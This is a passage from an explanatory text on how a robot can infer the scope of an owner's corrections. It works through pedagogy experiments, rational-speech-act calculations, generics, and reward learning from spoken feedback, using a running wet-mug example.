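This matters for remarks like "Put it on the steel counter", which tell the learner what to do as well as what to avoid. A learner that responds like the children could conclude that mugs may go only on the counter, even though the owner objected to just one table. A learner that applies natural liberty to "Not there" could make the opposite mistake and put the next wet mug on the pine.

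### When the teacher has not shown everything

Both closure principles fail if the teacher left something out. Bonawitz and colleagues measured what learners miss when they assume the teacher left nothing out. They used a toy with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked when pulled, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. In the teaching condition, an experimenter told preschool children that she would show them how the toy worked, then demonstrated only the squeaker. In the other conditions, she gave the same demonstration but broke off to attend to something else, made the toy squeak apparently by accident, or demonstrated nothing. The 85 children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

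| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Different actions tried | Other functions found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| teaching | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| interrupted teaching | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| apparent accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| no demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children in the teaching condition explored less and found fewer functions than children in the other conditions, including those who had seen no demonstration. The model predicts this because a helpful teacher who knew about the light would have shown it. The children's inference was reasonable, but the experimenter had deliberately misled them.

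The interrupted condition shows that a teacherly manner alone does not produce the effect. The experimenter spoke to those children in the same way and showed them the same function, but they had reason to think she might have shown them more if she had not been interrupted. Similarly, if the phone rings just after the owner says "Not on the oak", the robot should not assume that everything else is fine.

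A second experiment with 64 children tested what they learn from lessons meant for someone else. Of the other three functions, children who overheard the experimenter teaching another child found an average of 0.75, close to the 0.50 found by those she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching an adult found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a lesson is complete only for people who know about as much as its intended learner, and that children expect adults to know different things. They can't rule out that children paid less attention to the lesson for the adult, though these children were just as likely to learn about the squeaker. Similarly, when a robot hears its owner correct a guest, the owner may have left out what the guest already knows.

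If the robot wrongly assumes that a list of permissions is complete, it over-generalizes by treating anything unlisted as forbidden. This mistake is harder to notice than wrongly assuming that a list of prohibitions is complete, because the robot, like the children who never found the light, gets no sign that it has missed anything.

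## What the choice of words adds: the rational-speech-act model

An owner who reacts to a single wet mug can't choose the example but can choose the words. They could say "Don't do that", "No wet things on wood" or "Nothing on the furniture", and the robot can consider why they chose one over the others. The rational-speech-act model, or RSA, treats this reasoning as Bayesian inference, much like the model of teachers who choose examples. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced RSA, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) gave it a more general form. The model builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that talking is a kind of rational action. Speakers choose words to be helpful, and listeners work out what a helpful speaker must have meant.

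### Three agents

The literal listener takes words at face value. It drops every rule under which the utterance would be false and keeps the others in proportion to their priors:

L₀(h | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(h) × P(h)

Here h is a candidate rule, u is an utterance and P(h) is the prior. The term ⟦u⟧(h) equals 1 if u is true when h is the owner's rule, and 0 otherwise.

The pragmatic speaker knows the rule and chooses words to inform the literal listener, while trying to save effort:

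S(u | h) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(h | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the time it takes to say. As in the teaching model, a higher value of the rationality parameter α means that the speaker picks the best utterance more reliably. Because exp and log undo each other, the right-hand side equals L₀(h | u)^α × e^(−αC(u)). Goodman and Frank's article prints the cost with a plus sign, but it must be subtracted to discourage long utterances.

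The pragmatic listener, which is the robot's part, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L₁(h | u) ∝ S(u | h) × P(h)

### The mug in three utterances

Suppose the owner can say only the three things above. "Don't do that" is true under N, M and B. "No wet things on wood" is true under M and B, because B forbids everything M forbids. "Nothing on the furniture" is true only under B. With the usual priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the literal listener would believe the following:

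| Utterance | N | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't do that" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "No wet things on wood" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| "Nothing on the furniture" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 1 and no costs, dividing each number by its column total gives the probability that the speaker chooses that utterance. An owner with rule N can truthfully say only "Don't do that", so its probability is 1. For an owner with M, the probability of "Don't do that" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.625), or 0.444, which leaves 0.556 for "No wet things on wood". The column for B adds up to 1.675, so an owner with B says "Don't do that" with probability 0.179, "No wet things on wood" with 0.224 and "Nothing on the furniture" with 0.597.

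When the robot hears "Don't do that", it multiplies these probabilities by the priors. This gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 for N, 0.5 × 0.444 = 0.222 for M and 0.3 × 0.179 = 0.054 for B. The total is 0.476, and dividing by it gives posteriors of about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11. If the owner says "No wet things on wood" instead, the products are 0.278 for M and 0.067 for B, and the posteriors are 0.81 and 0.19.

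In both cases the robot narrows its conclusion because the owner could have stated a broader rule but didn't. After "Don't do that", the probability that the rule forbids the wet vase falls from 0.80 to 0.58, and the probability that it forbids the dry book falls from 0.30 to 0.11. With the earlier threshold of 0.2, the robot still avoids the vase but puts the book down.

### The same words in a hurry

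An owner who sees water spreading across the oak has no time for a full sentence. We can represent this by giving the two longer utterances a cost of 1, which multiplies their weights by e⁻¹, or 0.368. For an owner with M, the weight of "No wet things on wood" drops from 0.625 to 0.230, and the probability of "Don't do that" rises to 0.5/0.730, or 0.685. For an owner with B, the two longer utterances weigh 0.138 and 0.368, and the probability of "Don't do that" is 0.3/0.806, or 0.372. Multiplying the probabilities of "Don't do that" by the priors gives 0.200, 0.342 and 0.112. Dividing each by their sum, 0.654, gives posteriors of 0.31, 0.52 and 0.17.

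The table shows how the conclusion from "Don't do that" changes with the robot's assumptions about the owner.

| Rationality (α) | Cost of each longer utterance | N | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 1 | too high to pay | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

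Vague words suggest a narrow rule if the speaker had time to be precise. The same words shouted in haste are much weaker evidence for a narrow rule, and in the extreme case they don't change the priors. Once the cost passes about 1.5, B rises above 0.2 and the robot should leave the book alone.

Experiments support the idea that listeners take cost into account. Bergen, Goodman and Levy (2012), in *That's what she (could have) said*, gave each message in a communication game a dollar price. According to Goodman and Frank's summary, the effect of an available but unsent message on listeners depended on its price. Degen, Franke and Jäger (2013), in *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions*, varied how quickly the speaker could type on an on-screen keyboard, and listeners' interpretations changed as predicted.

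The robot may not know whether the owner is in a hurry. Goodman and Frank describe an extension, uncertain RSA, in which the listener infers the speaker's situation s along with the meaning:

L(h, s | u) ∝ S(u | h, s) × P(s) × P(h)

Suppose the owner is equally likely to be calm, with no utterance taking more effort than another, or so rushed that "Don't do that" is all they can say. The posteriors are then 0.27 for N, 0.49 for M and 0.24 for B. The probability that the owner is rushed also rises, from 0.5 to 0.68, because a calm person would often have said more. Hearing panic in the owner's voice would help the robot tell that the owner is rushed.

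A short message can work well if the listener already knows enough to complete it. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested this with spoken alerts. Its 114 participants watched the readings of four drones and clicked on any that became critical. One assistant announced every problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low". The other used an RSA model of what the person knew from a briefing, and said only "battery low" when the model predicted that they could work out which drone it meant. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they caught more problems with the second assistant. The gain was largest in scenes where people knew less beforehand, although earlier simulations had predicted it would be largest for the best-briefed listeners. This was probably because the assistant used the time it saved to tell people about problems they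 didn't expect.

### Where the size principle comes from

Frank and Goodman's original version of the model leads directly to the size principle. Imagine a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use one word to pick out one of them. A literal listener who gives equal probability to every object that fits a word w will give each of them 1/|w|, where |w| is the number of objects that fit. With α at 1 and equal costs, the speaker's equation becomes

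P(w | object) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

where the sum covers all the words that fit the object. This speaker prefers words that fit fewer objects. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so someone who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time. Someone who means the blue square has to choose between "blue" and "square", which fit two objects each, and says "blue" half the time. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should therefore give the blue square 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

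In the experiment, people divided $100 among the possible answers. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use, and another of 263 bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group (276 people, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*) bet on the object without understanding the word, which measured the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation is somewhat inflated by cases where only one answer was possible, and it falls to 0.87 when predictions of 0 and 100 are excluded.

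In the mug example, the size principle applies to the number of true things the owner could say instead of the number of forbidden actions. An owner who picked a true utterance at random would say "Don't do that" with probability 1 under N, 1/2 under M and 1/3 under B. These probabilities give the first row of the table above. If the owner prefers informative words, the last two probabilities fall to 0.444 and 0.179, so the correction favors the narrow rule more strongly.

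But the number of actions a rule forbids no longer matters. The choice of words favors N over B by only 5.6 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 under strong sampling, and the 5.6 to 1 ratio would be the same if B forbade 90 actions instead of 50.

The size principle cannot separate M from X, the rule against leaving marks, because the two rules are equally wide, but the choice of words can. Suppose X is added to the list with its earlier prior of 0.25, and the owner could also have said "Nothing that leaves marks", which is true only under X. Hearing "Don't do that" then raises the odds of M over X from 1.5 to about 2.8, because an owner who cared about marks could have said so unambiguously.

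### What else the owner could have said

All these results depend on which utterances the robot thinks the owner considered. The table shows what "Don't do that" implies under four such assumptions, with α = 1 and no utterance costs.

| Utterances available to the owner | N | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't do that" alone | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| that and "No wet things on wood" | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
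| those two and "Nothing on the furniture" | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| those three and "I only mind wet mugs on the oak" | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

In the last row, an owner with rule N now has a precise way to express it, so the vague "Don't do that" counts against N instead of for it. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. "Some of the letters had checks inside" suggests that not all did, because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "some but not all", and by the same reasoning, not saying that suggests that all did.

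One reply is that longer phrases take more effort, which the model counts as a cost. If the new utterance has a cost of 3 and the others have a cost of 0, the posteriors return to 0.37, 0.51 and 0.12. That seems reasonable for the mug, since pointing at it and saying "Don't do that" already covers a narrow rule, and few owners would bother with the longer sentence. Another reply is that some inferences don't need a hand-picked list of alternative utterances. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues this for why "pockets" suggests more than one pocket when "a pocket" would be true in the same situations. But the mug example does depend on the list.

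Children's errors suggest that listeners also need to think of what the speaker could have said instead. Goodman and Frank describe a study in which most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. Yet three-year-olds can make similar inferences in simple games where the alternatives are objects in front of them. One explanation is that the older children could do the reasoning but didn't think of "all" as an alternative to "some". A small child who hears "Don't do that" may likewise fail to narrow the rule because they don't think of "Nothing on the furniture" as something a parent could have said.

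Researchers have usually written the list of alternatives themselves. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, say that modellers sometimes choose alternatives to improve the model's predictions. This is the most serious objection to RSA for corrections, because a modeller could produce any row of the table by choosing the right list.

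A language model can generate the list of alternatives, so that researchers don't choose it to suit the result. *(RSA)^2* (2025) describes a system that has a language model complete the speaker's line 50 times and uses the model's probabilities to estimate how likely a person is to consider each alternative. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), language models had to convey a position on a scale, and RSA speakers did better with 32 alternatives than with 10. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judging them, especially on formal questions. For the mug, the calculation needs both a list of what an annoyed owner might say and a judgment of whether "No wet things on wood" is true under B. A language model could probably produce the list but might do worse at the judgment.

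### "We don't put wet things on wood"

The calculation treats "No wet things on wood" as a rule without exceptions, but people often correct each other with looser general statements. "We don't put wet things on wood" can be true in a household that washes its wooden chopping board every day. Linguists call statements about kinds, such as "Birds fly", generics, and statements about what someone regularly does, such as "John runs", habituals. They are hard to define by counting cases. For example, "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" doesn't, although about half of robins fit each description.

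Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, propose that such a statement is true if the property's prevalence is above a threshold, but that the words leave the threshold open. Prevalence, p, is the probability that the next case will have the property. The listener infers it together with the threshold θ:

L(p, θ | u) ∝ δ(p > θ) × P(θ) × P(p)

Here δ(p > θ) is 1 when p is above θ and 0 otherwise. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the chance that p exceeds the threshold is p. Summing over thresholds therefore gives L(p | u) ∝ p × P(p), which weights each prevalence's prior probability by the prevalence.

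For a correction, p can be the share of cases in which the owner would object when something wet is put on bare wood. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to p = 0, 0.2 to p = 0.5, and 0.4 to p = 0.9. The statement rules out p = 0 and changes the other two probabilities to 0.22 and 0.78, which raises the expected value of p from 0.46 to 0.81. The robot should avoid putting the wet vase on the shelf, but it can still allow some exceptions, such as the chopping board.

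A speaker then decides whether to make the statement or stay silent, depending on which would bring the listener's belief closer to the truth. "Robins lay eggs" is useful because many animals don't lay eggs at all. "Robins are female" adds nothing, because listeners already expect about half of any species to be female.

Tessler and Goodman tested this on three kinds of statement.

| Statements | People judging them | Variance explained |
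|---|---|---|
| 30 about animals, such as "Robins lay eggs" | 96 | 99.8% |
| 93 cases of a person's habits, such as "Bill smokes cigarettes" | 150 | 89% |
| 8 combinations of evidence about invented herbs and fertilizers | 358 | 84% |

A version with one fixed threshold explained 93% of the variance for animals but only 30% for habits. People agreed that someone who climbed mountains three times in a year "climbs mountains", but they wouldn't say that someone who ran three times in a year "runs". In the herb study, at least half of participants agreed that a herb "makes animals sleepy" when it worked 20% of the time and most other herbs did nothing. Very few agreed when the other herbs nearly always worked.

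In a follow-up study on habits, participants read that Bill had smoked three times in the past month, and some also read that he had quit the day before. Across all the habits in the study, such news lowered agreement with the habitual statement (such as "Bill smokes") from 85% to 29%, even though the past behavior was the same. The model explained 93% of the variance when it used people's predictions about the future, but 3% when it used past frequency. So if the owner says "We don't put wet things on wood", the robot should treat it as a claim about what happens from now on, and the wet glass the owner left on the table last week is weak evidence against it.

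### What one general statement is worth

Under this model, a general statement has the same effect on a listener as one positive example, because both multiply the probability of each prevalence p by p. If the listener starts out considering all prevalences equally likely, the probability they give to the next case having the property is 2/3 after one positive example, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three.

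*How many observations is one generic worth?* (Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum, 2020) tested whether people treat the two as equal. Participants imagined arriving on another planet, where a scientist introduced them to birds called feps. The scientist either said "Feps have white wings" or showed them one to four feps, deliberately or by accident. Participants then estimated the chance that another fep would have white wings, and did the same for a flower and an object that squeaked. The analysis included 347 people in the first experiment and 339 in the second, where the scientist also named the feature when showing each example.

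In the table, a Bayes factor well above 1 is evidence that the examples and the general statement have the same effect, and one well below 1 is evidence that their effects differ.

| Examples compared with one general statement | Feature not named | Feature named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deliberate | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 2 deliberate | 2.8 | 730 |
| 3 deliberate | 120 | 1,500 |
| 2 accidental | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
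| 3 accidental | 33 | 8,100 |

One statement was therefore worth about two or three deliberate examples, rather than one. Tessler and colleagues suggest that listeners expect higher thresholds because a statement with a very low threshold would be almost uninformative. The algebra supports this, because if the threshold has density 2θ instead of a uniform density, the probability that p exceeds it is p², and the statement has the same effect as two examples.

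This exchange rate measures how confidently people extend a known property to the next member of a known category, but it doesn't settle how wide the category is, which is the main problem with a correction. Three strongly sampled objections to wet mugs would favor N and make the robot less careful with the wet vase. Saying "We don't put wet things on wood" would make it more careful with the vase, because the sentence names the action description. An owner who wants the robot to keep wet things off the pine shelf would therefore do better to say that sentence once than to object to the mug three times.

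### Do people reason this way?

As with rules drawn from a grammar, a close match to a group's average doesn't show what each person believed. Cognition and Culture's *Article for November* raises this objection to Frank and Goodman's 2012 experiment. Participants could divide their money, so they could express uncertainty, but the averages don't show how many did.

People also seem to reason to a limited depth. Goodman and Frank report several experiments in which participants performed at chance when the right answer required more steps than a listener reasoning about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, modelled people individually and found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of them. This limit makes little difference in the mug example. If the owner chose words for a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one,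 and the robot knew it, the posteriors would change from 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11 to 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06. Not reasoning about the owner's choice of words at all would make more difference, because a purely literal robot would stay at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to the literal listener, arguing that Grice's account doesn't need one and that a speaker who talks to such a listener is naive rather than pragmatic. Goodman and Frank include the literal listener to stop an endless regress and to bring the literal meaning of words into the calculation. They present RSA as a description of what people infer, not of the mental steps they take. That is a fair defense of the model's predictions, but it gives up any claim that people imagine a literal listener.

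Speakers don't always choose words as the model assumes, either. They regularly give more detail than a listener needs to identify an object. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) explains this within RSA as a trade-off between speaking effort and informativeness, so extra detail can be rational. A robot should still learn its owner's habits, because "Don't do that" is more informative from someone who usually explains everything than from someone who never does.

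Another objection is that a modeller who sets α and the costs after seeing the data can fit almost anything. The 2012 experiment largely avoids this, since Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1, gave all words the same cost and measured the priors on separate people. Tessler and Goodman did fit α to people's judgments about animals, and got 2.47. But they used one value for all 30 statements, and their model beat the fixed-threshold version, which had two more adjustable parameters. Using a fitted value in a different setting is harder to justify. With α at 2.47, "Don't do that" would give 0.50 for N, 0.46 for M and 0.03 for B, but nobody has shown that an annoyed owner chooses words as carefully as a participant judging sentences about animals.

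A language model may reach the right interpretation without this kind of reasoning. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but sound absurd as assertions. The models mostly recognized that these sentences were odd, and accepted them more often when the speaker was only reading aloud. But their answers about what a speaker in a given situation would say didn't match their answers about what situation a speaker must be in, and their written reasoning often relied on a remembered rule about these sentences. A model could similarly remember that "Don't do that" usually means something narrow, and apply this rule even when an owner had no time to say anything else.

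## From spoken comments to a reward function

A rule only forbids or allows. A learner can instead infer what the owner values, in the form of a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Systems that learn from comments often use a weighted sum of features:

R(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + wₖφₖ(a)

Here φ₁(a) is 1 if action a has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w₁ is how much the owner likes or dislikes that feature. A weight applies wherever its feature occurs, so a comment about one mug can change how the robot treats a vase it has never seen. Weights also allow trade-offs. If the owner mildly dislikes having things on the furniture (−2) but badly wants a book within reach (+5), the robot should put the book on the table, which rule B would forbid.

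### The feature sets the scope

Suppose the robot describes its actions with three features.

| Action | Wet | Wooden surface | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet mug on the oak table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wet vase on the pine shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dry book on the oak table | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| wet mug on the steel counter | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The owner objects to the first action, and the robot treats the objection as a penalty of 10. If the robot attaches the penalty to "wet", the penalty also covers the vase and the mug on the counter, but not the book. If it chooses "wooden surface", the penalty also covers the vase and the book, but not the mug on the counter. If it chooses "furniture", the penalty covers all four actions. The robot's choice of feature therefore determines the scope of the correction, as the choice among N, M and B did before.

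None of these choices gives rule M, "wet things on bare wood". The robot could split the penalty, with −5 for "wet" and −5 for "wooden surface", but it would also give −5 to a dry book on oak and to a wet mug on steel. A reward function can only generalize along the features it has, so to represent M exactly the robot needs a fourth feature that is present only when something wet is on bare wood.

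### From a comment to a weight

The original method comes from *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback* (2021), by Sumers, Ho and colleagues. Earlier systems usually took one fixed form of feedback, such as commands or scores, but this one accepts whatever people type. It splits each message at the punctuation, and a classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled remarks sorts the pieces into three kinds. The kind determines which features a piece is about.

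| Kind | Example | Features the remark is about |
|---|---|---|
| evaluative | "Not a good move" | those of what the learner just did |
| imperative | "Top left would have been better" | those of what it should have done |
| descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | those the remark names |

Keyword lists connect the remark's words to features, so "magenta" and "violet" both count as pink. VADER, a program designed for social media posts, then scores the remark's sentiment from −1 to 1. The system multiplies that score by 30, which gives "Not a good move" a final score of −10.

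The last step is a Bayesian regression, which looks for weights that would explain the sentiment:

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, ½)

Here ζ is the sentiment, w is the list of weights, and f marks the features the remark is about, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The ½ is the variance of the noise. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts it between −10 and 10 with a probability of about 95%. After one remark, the new mean of weight i is

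wᵢ = 25 fᵢ ζ / (25 Σ fⱼ² + ½)

Suppose the owner says "Wet things are bad", with a sentiment of −10. This remark is descriptive and names one feature, so f is (1, 0, 0). The weight of "wet" becomes 25 × (−10) / 25.5, or −9.8, and the other two weights stay at 0. If the owner instead says "Not a good move", the remark is about everything the robot did, so f is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each weight becomes −83.3 / 8.83, or −9.4. The table shows how several remarks, each with a sentiment of +10 or −10, would change the scores of other actions.

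| Remark about the wet mug on oak | Wet vase on pine | Dry book on oak | Wet mug on steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a good move" | −28.3 | −18.9 | −18.9 |
| "Wet things are bad" | −9.8 | 0 | −9.8 |
| "Bare wood is a bad place" | −9.8 | −9.8 | 0 |
| "Wet things on wood are bad" | −19.2 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| "The steel counter would have been better" | +19.2 | +9.6 | +19.2 |

The vaguest remark has the widest effect, because the robot applies the criticism to every feature of what it did. In the rational-speech-act model, by contrast, vague words from an owner who is not in a hurry suggest a narrow rule.

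A later comment can shift the blame, because after "Not a good move" the variance of each weight is still about 17, compared with 0.5 for "wet" after "Wet things are bad". If the owner then says "Good job" about a dry book on the oak, with a sentiment of +10, the weights of "wooden surface" and "furniture" rise to about +8, and that of "wet" falls to about −39. The regression now attributes the problem to the water, although neither comment mentioned it.

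The last row of the table shows a learning mistake. The wet mug on the steel counter is wet and on furniture, so praise for it raises both weights. The wet mug on the oak shares those features and also scores +19.2, so the robot has no preference between the place the owner recommended and the one the owner objected to. A learner that subtracted the features of what it did from those of what it should have done would correctly learn only "no wooden surface".

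### When silence counts against a feature

Sumers and colleagues call this learner "literal" and compare it with a "pragmatic" one that adds two rules. First, if a remark names something without detectable sentiment, the learner treats it as mild praise, with a sentiment of +15. A teacher who types only "pink circles" probably means that pink circles are good. Second, after each update the learner makes a second update, with a sentiment of −30, for every feature the remark was not about, on the assumption that teachers mention what is useful and whatever they leave out is probably not worth pursuing.

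Both habits are shortcuts based on Grice's maxims. Unlike the rational-speech-act model, the learner doesn't account for what else the teacher could have said or how much effort that would have taken. So it makes the same deduction for a feature whether the teacher typed for a minute or shouted one word.

In the game they used, the second habit narrows what the learner pursues. Objects come in three colors and three shapes, so there are nine kinds. The comment "Pink circles" has no detectable sentiment, so a literal learner leaves all nine weights at 0. The pragmatic learner gives pink circles a weight of 14.7. If its second update uses the same noise and scaling as the first, it also lowers the other eight weights to about −26 and actively avoids those objects. But suppose pink squares are the most valuable objects, and the teacher mentioned pink circles only because the learner had just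 missed some. The learner will then avoid pink squares until the teacher mentions them.

Lowering the values of unmentioned features makes the robot generalize less widely from praise but more widely from corrections. After "Wet things are bad", the robot gives "wet" −9.8 and then lowers "wooden surface" and "furniture" to −28.8 each. It now rates a dry book on the oak table much worse than anything that is merely wet, so it has over-generalized from a remark that named exactly the right feature.

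The first habit can even reverse a correction. "That's bare wood!" contains no words a sentiment program would recognize as negative, so the pragmatic robot takes it as praise and raises "wooden surface" to 14.7. It then prefers leaving the wet mug on the oak to moving it to the steel counter.

### Teaching a robot to collect shapes

These problems would have mattered less in the experiment, because teachers rarely described what to avoid. In each of 104 pairs, one person steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds at a time, picking up colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other person, the teacher, could see the shapes' values, and they could send chat messages after each round. Each pair played ten rounds, and the teachers sent 1,040 messages in all. About 63% of rounds contained evaluative remarks, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones. Teachers tended to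 start by describing the valuable shapes and switch to praise as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues then paired each of 148 new teachers with one of three artificial learners: the literal model, the pragmatic model, or a small neural network that learned how remarks relate to rewards from 388 rounds from the human pairs. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the best possible. For the last column, the learners saw only descriptive remarks, drawn at random from many teachers, and then played 100 new levels.

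| Learner | Live teachers | Replayed messages | Descriptive remarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| human | 44.3 | not tested | not tested |

The pragmatic learner performed almost as well as the human learners, even though the humans could also see their score after each round. It outperformed the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The two shortcuts helped most with descriptive remarks, as one would expect if teachers name what is good and leave out the rest.

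But the size of the deduction, −30, came from a search for the value that worked best in this game. The results also provide little evidence about "don't", because descriptive remarks with negative sentiment were so rare that the neural network never learned to interpret them correctly.

### When silence counts as indifference

If an owner complains about water and doesn't mention the wood, the wood may not matter to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a learner that makes this inference. People compare two options, say which they prefer, and name the features that decided it. The learner concludes that the features they left out made no difference.

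As in most systems that learn from comparisons, the chance that a person prefers option a to option b depends on their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b))

The learner also asks for a preference on each feature separately, such as which of two mushrooms has the better color, and gives the two kinds of answer equal weight.

The learner uses what the owner leaves out to create extra comparisons. Suppose the owner prefers a dry book on the steel counter to a wet mug on the oak table, "because it's dry". The owner didn't mention the surface or the object, so the learner swaps one or both between the two options and assumes the owner would still prefer the dry one. This gives three new comparisons.

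| Preferred | Rejected | What the learner swapped |
|---|---|---|
| dry book on steel | wet mug on oak | nothing (the owner's answer) |
| dry book on oak | wet mug on steel | the surface |
| dry mug on steel | wet book on oak | the object |
| dry mug on oak | wet book on steel | both |

The preferred option is dry in all four rows, but it is on steel in two and on oak in the other two. The surface no longer predicts the preference, so the learner pushes the surface's weight towards zero. If the options differ in k unmentioned features, one answer yields 2ᵏ − 1 extra comparisons, so the method helps most when there are many features and few of them matter.

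Whether this makes the robot generalize too far depends on the owner's rule. If the rule is M, the robot will wrongly avoid putting wet things on steel. If the rule is B, the robot will wrongly put dry books on the oak. Both errors come from treating "wood" or "furniture" as irrelevant when the owner simply hadn't mentioned it.

Peng and colleagues limit the risk of overgeneralizing by swapping only the values that appeared in the original pair. In the mug example, the learner would conclude that the difference between oak and steel didn't matter in this comparison, but would conclude nothing about lacquer or marble. A riskier alternative is to treat the surface as irrelevant everywhere and generate comparisons with every possible surface.

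They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a forager picks mushrooms with six features, such as color, smell and texture, and simulated users gave perfect answers. The full method needed fewer comparisons to find the best mushrooms than a learner told only which mushroom was better. Its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The second task used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 marked which of eight features each description mentioned, and the method again learned faster than a learner using comparisons alone.

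The mushroom result also held with 36 real participants, who each answered 30 questions. A third of them only chose between mushrooms, a third also compared each feature, and a third did both and described what mattered. The group that wrote descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the group that only chose, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Oddly, the group that chose and compared features was more frustrated and slower than the group that only chose, even though it had less to do than the group that also wrote descriptions.

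A bigger limitation is that participants were given the reward function. They knew which features counted and how to add up the points, so when they left a feature out, it was usually because it was worth nothing. An owner looking at a wet table has no such list, and may not mention the wood because it seems too obvious, or because they have never thought about whether they would mind a wet steel table.

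### Language models as interpreters

Sumers and colleagues needed keyword lists written for one game and a sentiment score that would be wrong for "That's bare wood!" Systems from 2025 and 2026 instead interpret comments with a language model, which can use the surrounding situation to identify what a remark is about. Some use the language model mainly to prepare the data. In *LILO* (2025), it converts free-form comments into preferences between options, which a separate statistical model learns from. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lets people add a reason to each comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions", and uses a language model to turn the reason into numbers the learner can use.

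A language model that decides which features matter will sometimes be wrong. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, tested two ways of using its answers with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The strict way deletes everything the language model calls irrelevant. If the model wrongly leaves out the laptop, no number of further examples can teach the robot about laptops. The lenient way keeps all the information but penalizes the learner when its reward changes with something supposedly irrelevant:

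penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |R(s with element j altered) − R(s)|

Here s is the state of the scene, and mⱼ is 1 if the language model labels element j as relevant and 0 if not. Strong evidence from demonstrations can outweigh this penalty. With the language model's own imperfect labels, the lenient version kept performing well as more demonstrations were added, while the strict version did poorly.

Hwang and colleagues also tried vague commands like "Stay away", which leave out the thing to avoid. A language model guessed the missing words by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest possible path, and its guesses included the right command 76% of the time. This step raised the share of elements marked as relevant that really were relevant from 53% to 71%, so the robot was less likely to generalize along the wrong feature. However, the share of relevant elements found fell slightly,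 from 91% to 88%.

*QuickLAP* takes a third view of what people leave out. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a physical correction, such as a tug on the steering wheel, with what the person says at the same moment. A language model reads the remark and estimates which weights should change, by how much, and how sure it is. The system treats this estimate as a noisy measurement of what the person wants, and updates each weight by

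change in wᵢ = (σᵢ² Δᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1)

Here Δᵢ is how much the physical correction changed feature i, μᵢ is the change in weight that the language model inferred from the words, and σᵢ² is the model's uncertainty about that change. Λᵢ is how strongly the system keeps the weight near its current value, and it is large for features the remark wasn't about.

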